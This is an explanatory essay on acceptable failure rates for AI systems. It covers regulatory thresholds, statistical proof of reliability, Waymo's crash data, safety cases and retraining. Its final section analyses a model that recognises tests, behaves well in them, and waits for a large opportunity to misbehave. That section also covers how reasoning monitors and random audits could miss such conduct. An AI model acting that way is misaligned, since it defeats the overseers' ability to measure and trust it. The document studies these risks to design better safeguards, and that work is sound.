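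The first figure applies to an internal benchmark that xAI built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, rather than to real traffic, and outsiders can't inspect the queries. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of the August framework, points out that xAI did not specify whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. This matters a great deal because people seeking such information have every reason to use jailbreaks. A limit of 1 in 20 would also fall in the lowest safety integrity level and do little to stop someone who keeps asking.

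MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie, so the second figure, one half, limits how often the model may lie under that pressure, not in ordinary conversations. But xAI gave no reason for choosing either one half or 1 in 20. The Future of Life Institute noted that neither number was linked to a particular threat or safeguard.

xAI also applied the limits loosely. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company played down the MASK results for a coding model on the grounds that few people would use it as a general assistant, although the framework made no such exception. It also did not say whether the model had met the 1-in-20 limit. The critique calls both thresholds "near-meaningless" as evidence of safety. That is fair as far as catastrophic risk is concerned, but the numbers did at least let outsiders ask whether xAI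 had kept to them.

They can no longer do so because xAI (2026) dropped both numbers in the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026. The company now promises to consider risk tiers, safety margins and all the available evidence, and to release a model only if the risks are "acceptable", but it gives no figures for any of these.

Whether a model meets a failure limit depends heavily on the test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model wrongly complied with 0.00 of harmful chat requests, and with 0.01 to 0.02 when users added jailbreaks. On AgentHarm, which tests harmful tasks for agents, the rate was 0.30. Under a general limit of 1 in 20, the model would easily pass the chat tests, but its AgentHarm rate would be six times the limit. The 0.00 is rounded, so the measured rate could be anything below 1 in 200.

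Other developers mostly set limits on what a model *can* do. In the November 2025 comparison, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used such thresholds, nearly all of them stated in words. Meta, for example, would stop development if a model could uniquely enable a catastrophic attack from start to finish. The institute found no public framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" level, for example, includes models that can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

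A capability threshold has an advantage for rare and extreme harms, because a model that can't design a pathogen is safe in that respect however often it agrees to try. But once a model crosses the threshold, safety depends on how often its safeguards fail, so evaluators also need to set an acceptable failure rate. Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative, with allowance for uncertainty, so that people can tell when a model is getting close. They add that nobody has published an authoritative set of thresholds.

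### What the EU Code of Practice asks

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its part on safety the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. That part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains no acceptable failure rate. It asks each developer to do the following for every serious risk it identifies:

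- define measurable tiers of risk, based on capabilities and, if useful, on how the model tends to behave or on estimates of risk
- include at least one tier that the model has not reached
- explain how these tiers will decide whether the risk is acceptable, and why that is enough
- add a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people get around

For risks the Code does not list, a developer may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Risk estimates can be numbers or words such as "moderate".

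What xAI did for its two figures would not meet the requirement to justify a limit. The safety margin also matters for a failure rate. If the airline can tolerate 6 payments to strangers per 100,000 requests, but fraudsters might become twice as successful after release, it should approve the agent only if the measured rate is 3 per 100,000 or lower. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers' thresholds often lack such a margin.

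But a developer can satisfy the Code with a limit that no other company shares and that the public can't check. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office their unredacted frameworks and explain each update, so regulators may see figures that a public version leaves out. How meaningful the limits are will depend on how often the Office rejects weak justifications.

### Who should decide

Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, public agencies usually define the acceptable level of risk and companies have to prove that they meet it. AI companies mostly do both themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores these companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria from AI and other high-risk industries, notes that legislation uses the frameworks as a point of reference.

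Khlaaf and Myers West object to this on democratic grounds. They cite Starr's view that in a democracy, technical experts should measure the risk, while elected representatives and regulators decide how much of it society will bear. Developers who set their own tolerance do both, and they profit from setting it high. xAI's deleted limits support this objection because they show that a company can remove a rule it wrote itself, which it could not do with a legal limit.

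The case against public limits is mainly practical. An agency that set a number today would have little incident data to base it on, and the number might be out of date within a year. A limit could also encourage developers to pass one measurable test and neglect whatever the test leaves out. Participants in the OECD's discussion warned that a precise probability can obscure the value judgement involved in choosing it. They wanted governments, developers, civil society and the public all to take part in setting thresholds.

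These doubts apply more to the failure rate than to the level of harm behind it. A public body can decide how many people a product may injure in a year without understanding a model's parameters. Touzet and colleagues describe an arrangement in which developers estimate the real-world harm from a system, independent experts audit the estimate, and regulators compare it with a tolerance that society has set in advance. The developer would still work out the failure rate for its own product, since it knows the traffic and the safeguards, but it could not raise the tolerance. This would work best for harms that people can count, such as fraud or injuries, and much less well for loss of control over an AI system, where there is no record of past cases and any estimate of the probability is open to dispute.

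### Behaviours that need an absolute bar

Touzet and colleagues argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove that it is zero instead of estimating it. All five industries in their review combine probabilities with fixed requirements. For example, an aircraft must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. The US Navy's submarine safety programme certifies a hull only on verifiable evidence, such as tests and measurements, not on estimated probabilities.

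These requirements are stricter than a failure rate, but they guarantee only that the system survives a particular event. An aircraft that can climb on its remaining engines can still crash for another reason. Practice in the other industries supports listing specific situations in which failure is unacceptable and setting a probability limit for everything else.

Touzet and colleagues accept that current AI cannot provide even guarantees of this kind. Engineers can analyse a reactor using known physical laws, but a model's behaviour results from training, and nobody can list all the ways it might go wrong. A model may also find a way around a rule that seemed to have no loopholes. They therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems.

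Until then, firm guarantees have to come from outside the model, for example from a permission check that rejects any payment to an account that doesn't match the booking. The guarantee holds only if the agent has no other way to pay. The check also doesn't stop a payment to a thief who has already changed the account details in the booking, so the airline still needs to set an acceptable failure rate for that case.

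This approach works for actions, because code can check an account number, but it works much less well for words. No simple rule can determine whether a page of chemistry would help a poisoner, so the developer needs a classifier, which has its own error rate. If even a tiny rate is intolerable, the developer must remove the capability from the model, restrict who can use it, or not release the model.

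A developer can still adopt a rule of zero tolerance for such behaviour, as long as it makes clear that the rule is a commitment about its own conduct, such as withdrawing the model after any confirmed case, and not a claim that the model never fails. No number of clean runs can prove that claim, but outsiders can check whether the developer keeps its commitment. However, the commitment takes effect only after the first failure, so it cannot replace prevention when one failure could be a catastrophe.

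## Showing that a model meets the limit

After setting a limit, the airline has to decide who bears the burden of proof. It can block the agent only if there is strong evidence that the agent exceeds the limit, or release it only if there is strong evidence that it meets the limit. With few runs, these two rules often lead to opposite verdicts.

Suppose the agent may wrongly deny at most 1% of requests, and the airline tests it on 100. Under the presumption of safety, the airline blocks the agent after four or more failures, because an agent exactly at the limit would fail that often less than 5% of the time. An agent that fails 3% of requests passes this test 65% of the time. Under the presumption of danger, the airline needs 299 runs without a failure, so even a perfect agent can't pass with only 100 runs. With 1,000 runs, the airline would release an agent with up to 15 failures under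 the presumption of safety, but only up to four under the presumption of danger.

A developer who benefits from the presumption of safety has a reason to test as little as possible. Under the presumption of danger, weak evidence counts against the developer, but this can also keep a good system out of use. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calls the chance of rejecting a good system the *producer's risk* and the chance of accepting a bad one the *consumer's risk*. The presumption of danger caps the consumer's risk at a fixed level, usually 5%, so it suits failures that mainly hurt people other than the developer.

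### What a demonstration costs

Under the presumption of danger, showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent runs without a failure. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, averages 1.5 failures in 30,000 runs, so it has a 78% chance of failing the test. Allowing some failures gives good models a better chance of passing but takes more runs.

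| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Model twice as good as required passes | Model ten times as good passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,000 | 31% | 92% |
| 5 | 105,000 | 57% | over 99% |
| 10 | 170,000 | 77% | over 99% |

The airline has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans to allow no failures, sees one and then extends the test to 47,000 runs, the chance of passing an agent exactly at the limit rises from 5% to 7.6%.

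Showing that a model fails in no more than 1 in 10 million runs takes about 30 million runs without a failure. Ten thousand copies of the model could finish that many one-minute runs in 50 hours, so computing time may not be the main obstacle. But the evaluator also needs 30 million independent, realistic scenarios. A grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable runs would leave people 30,000 false alarms to check. If the grader also misses a tenth of real failures, the test needs 33 million runs.

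Testing only the situations where the failure can happen may require far fewer runs. The airline's limit of 6 payments to strangers per 100,000 requests takes about 50,000 clean runs to demonstrate. If all such payments come from fraud, and fraudsters make 1% of requests, only about 500 of those runs could include such a payment. The airline could test 500 fraud attempts instead, as long as they represent the attempts it will face.

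### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single computer would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but they thought a developer could rarely afford more than ten.

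Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. An AI model partly fits this exception because copies are easy to make and can run in parallel. But they warn that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it, which is still true of many AI tasks.

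Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. If a system has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, and the observer starts with no other evidence about it, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. After 30,000 runs without a failure, the airline would therefore have only an even chance of getting through the next 30,000 without one. Better mathematics can't remove this limit because the problem is a shortage of evidence.

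Fixing each failure that appears doesn't solve the problem either. In data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Common faults show up early, and the rarer ones take longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

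The argument doesn't rule out extremely reliable software. US telephone switches reportedly met a target of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. But people learned this from years of use, not from tests before release.

Aviation authorities certified software on good engineering practice, without a numerical failure rate, because they didn't trust the available estimates. UK nuclear guidelines didn't let anyone assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more safety had to get it from something other than that software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

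### What driverless cars have shown

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

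Showing that cars are better than people takes longer. If *H* is the human death rate and *r* the cars' true rate, the number of miles needed is

*n* = *r* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*H* − *r*))²

where 1.645 sets the chance of wrongly declaring the cars safer at 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For cars that are 20% safer, the formula gives 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Dropping the 0.842 reduces the distance to 5 billion miles but leaves only an even chance of success.

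The test distance required depends on the standard of proof. Kalra and Paddock mention a *non-inferiority test*, which only has to show that the cars are at most slightly worse than human drivers. If society accepted cars up to 20% worse, while expecting them to be 20% better, the distance would fall by three-quarters, to about 2.8 billion miles. They also expect injuries to be much easier to study than deaths, because injuries are about 70 times as common.

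Driverless taxis have since supplied much of this evidence. Waymo, which operates them in five US metropolitan areas, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The second row corresponds to about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference this large. But Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't answer Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths. The distance driven was also just short of the 275 million miles that would be enough to answer that question if nobody died.

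The benchmark depends on several adjustments. Waymo raises the human injury rate because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that correction, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. Waymo also weights the human figures by where its cars drive, but has no data to adjust for the time of day.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did its own study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It counted crashes that a person would typically report to the police and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in four cities. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million driverless miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to the company's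 own figure.

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but that Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers in Austin, on a small sample. Waymo reports 84% fewer *injury* crashes in Austin, so the comparison there depends on which crashes are counted and which period the data cover. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. None of these figures shows how the cars would perform in heavy snow.

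This record is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's argument that test driving could not establish safety before release. Most of the evidence came from carrying passengers. Injury crashes were common enough to count, and the improvement was much easier to detect because it was far larger than 20%. An AI developer can expect similar success with failures that happen often and have a reliable human benchmark, but not with a catastrophe that has never happened.

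### Adding earlier evidence

A Bayesian calculation can combine test results with other evidence, such as experience with similar products. In a simple version, the other evidence counts as extra clean runs. If the airline's experience counts as 20,000 clean runs, 10,000 new clean runs give the same upper limit as 30,000 would without that experience.

The 20,000 is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini show that anyone who wants to claim an even chance of a million hours without failure, after testing for only a thousand, must practically believe that claim before testing starts. The conclusion then comes almost entirely from the prior belief.

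*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires a much simpler prior. The evaluator states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some low value ε, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. In the worst case for a limit *L*, the rate is either exactly ε or just above *L*. After *n* clean runs, the probability that the model meets the limit is then at least

θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *L*)^*n*]

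Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and ε is 1 in 100,000.

| Confidence before the test | Clean runs needed for 95% afterwards |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33,000 |
| 75% | 21,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

Good earlier evidence can therefore replace nearly three-quarters of the testing. But if the airline claims 90% confidence when its evidence justifies only 50%, its 8,300 clean runs support a final confidence of 68%, not 95%.

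### Why failure rates may not be multiplied

A second safeguard can reduce failures without making the model more reliable. Suppose the agent accepts 1% of forged documents and a separate identity check also accepts 1%. If a forgery that fools the agent is no more likely than any other to fool the check, the rates can be multiplied, and only 0.01% of forgeries get past both. Otherwise, the share is higher.

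But some forgeries are better than others. Suppose 2% are expert work, and that the agent and the check each accept 40% of these but only 0.2% of the rest. Each still accepts about 1% overall. The share that gets past both is

0.02 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.002 × 0.002 = 0.32%

This is 32 times the multiplied figure, even though the two safeguards err independently on any given forgery. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in software. When one program fails on an input, that suggests the input is hard, so another program is more likely to fail on it too.

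Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who collected 27 separately written versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, still reports clear evidence that using separately built versions improves reliability somewhat. Two AI models that learned from similar data probably share more blind spots than an AI model and an ordinary account check do.

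Without evidence that the safeguards fail independently, the airline can assume only that the two together let through no more forgeries than the better one does alone, which is 1% in this example. To claim a lower rate, it has to test both safeguards on the same forgeries and count those that get past both. It would need about 30,000 forgeries to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 do, so adding a safeguard makes the system safer but doesn't make a very low rate easier to prove.

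### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits the harm while evidence accumulates. After 30,000 test runs without a failure, the airline's upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If the agent handles 1% of the airline's million yearly requests, even at the upper limit it would pay a stranger only about once a year, at a cost of about $5,000. If those 10,000 requests also produce no failures, the upper limit falls to 7.5 in 100,000 and the airline can let the agent handle more.

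Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no prior evidence should give each doubling of the total number of runs an even chance of producing a failure. Going from 30,000 runs to 30 million takes ten doublings. A chat service with a billion responses a day produces 30 million in 43 minutes, while the airline would need 30 years. The service can therefore collect evidence about very rare failures quickly if it can recognise them, but its users suffer those failures.

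Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability, with rules that regulators revise as results come in. This works when society can tolerate the early failures. If one failure could be catastrophic, even a pilot study is too dangerous without other evidence.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with the evidence for each step. Waymo uses one to explain how it decides that its cars can drive on public roads without a human driver. It uses its crash statistics to check those decisions after release, not to make them.

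A safety case is most useful when it states the assumptions that connect the test results to the claim.

| Assumption about the refund agent | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Future requests resemble the test requests | Random sample of recent traffic | Fraudsters change their methods |
| The grader catches nearly all failures | Comparison with human labels | A forgery that also fools people |
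| The account check blocks mismatched payments | Ordinary software tests | The agent gains another way to pay |
| The agent behaves the same in tests and in use | Tests that replay real requests | Signs that it recognises tests |

Doubt about an assumption can matter more than the measured rate. Suppose the tests support a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, but there is a 1% chance that the test requests miss something important and the true rate is 1 in 1,000. The average over both possibilities is about 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times the claimed rate. Running more tests of the same kind would hardly change that average. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a more cautious calculation that counts the system as failing whenever an assumption is false. Under this calculation, the airline couldn't claim a failure probability below 1% until it had reduced its doubt about the requests.

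A safety case can also leave out dangers its writer never considered. Touzet and colleagues point out that safety cases aren't meant to map every route to harm or estimate how likely and severe each one is. They recommend doing that work separately and using the results in the safety case. An outside reviewer is also useful because the developer, who usually writes the argument, wants it to succeed.

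### How much evidence survives retraining

Strictly, runs without failure are evidence only about the version that produced them. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about ordinary bug fixes. A fix can introduce a new fault, and nobody can say in advance how bad it might be. They see no way to become confident in the new version except to run it for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. Retraining a model can change far more of its behaviour than a typical bug fix does.

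When failures are rare, comparing the new version with the old one doesn't avoid the need for many runs. Suppose the old agent passed 30,000 runs, and the new one is tested on 3,000 of the same requests and passes them all. The comparison shows no change, but a new kind of failure could occur in up to 0.1% of requests, which is ten times the limit of 1 in 10,000.

Earlier versions can still provide prior evidence. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a process, Littlewood and Strigini give the chance that it will succeed again after *n* successes in a row as

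(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

After eight successful retrainings, the estimated chance that the ninth will succeed is 90%. If success means a failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000, conservative Bayesian inference would let the airline approve the ninth retraining after 8,300 clean runs instead of 30,000. But showing that the eight earlier versions were that good would have taken about 300,000 clean runs each. The ninth retraining must also resemble the others, and there is no accepted way to measure whether adding baggage claims is a similar change to updating the refund policy.

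Some evidence carries over to a retrained model more easily. Retraining doesn't affect an account check written in ordinary code, so an airline that retrains often should rely as much as possible on safeguards outside the model. The airline can reuse its scenarios if its customers haven't changed, but it can reuse the grader's error rates only after confirming them on the new version's responses. Waymo approves each software release before using it, rather than relying on the record of earlier releases.

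### A model that chooses when to misbehave

All the calculations so far assume that failures occur at random, so that a large enough sample of test runs will include some. A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them breaks this assumption. If it recognises a share *d* of the test runs and never fails in those, only *n*(1 − *d*) of the *n* runs are informative. With 30,000 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate in real use rises from 0.01% to 1% if *d* is 99%, and to 100% if the model recognises every test.

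This can happen without a deliberate plan, as with MacDiarmid's model, which looked aligned only in chat tests. A deliberate plan would be harder to detect because the model could adapt to new tests.

A model could also behave well in nearly all real use and misbehave only when the opportunity was large enough. Its measured failure rate would be low and correct, but a poor guide to the danger. Suppose an agent misbehaves once in 10 million requests. At $5,000 per failure, the average cost is a twentieth of a cent per request. If the agent waits for a chance to misdirect $50 million, the average cost at the same failure rate is $5 per request, more than twice the airline's budget of $2. Ordinary faults can also be expensive, but they don't occur specifically when the most money is at stake.

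One reply is to make tests so realistic that the model can't tell them from real use. Replayed conversations already come close to this for ordinary traffic. But the situations that matter most may never have occurred, so there may be nothing to replay. A developer can invent them, but a capable model may notice that an unusually tempting opportunity looks staged. Realism also can't help with a trigger that the test doesn't contain, such as a future date.

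Reading the model's reasoning can reveal a plan before the model acts on it, which counting failures can't do. This works only if the model writes the plan down. Training the model to stop producing suspicious reasoning may remove the warning without removing the behaviour.

Measurements of a model's internal states don't depend on what it writes, but researchers must first learn which states indicate misbehaviour. They can deliberately train models to misbehave and check whether a detector finds it. A detector that catches 95% of these planted cases may still miss a kind of misbehaviour that arose naturally. False alarms are also a problem, as when harmless medical advice shifted Kaplan's measurement of power-seeking. Touzet and colleagues say such work has had limited results so far, and doubt that observing a model in the laboratory can give certainty about how it will act elsewhere.

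Audits of live use don't need an artificial test. If the airline secretly checks a random 5% of the agent's actions, and a check always exposes misconduct, it has a 51% chance of catching an agent that misbehaves 14 times and a 95% chance of catching one that misbehaves 59 times. The agent can't recognise an audit, because a checked request looks the same as any other. But an agent that misbehaves only once escapes 95% of the time, and even when an audit catches it, that may be too late.

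To guard against a single irreversible act, the developer therefore has to limit what the model can do. The airline could cap each refund in ordinary code and keep the agent away from the rest of its payment system. These limits protect the airline even if the agent behaved well in every test only because it was waiting for a better opportunity, but they also prevent the agent from doing useful work that needs wider access.
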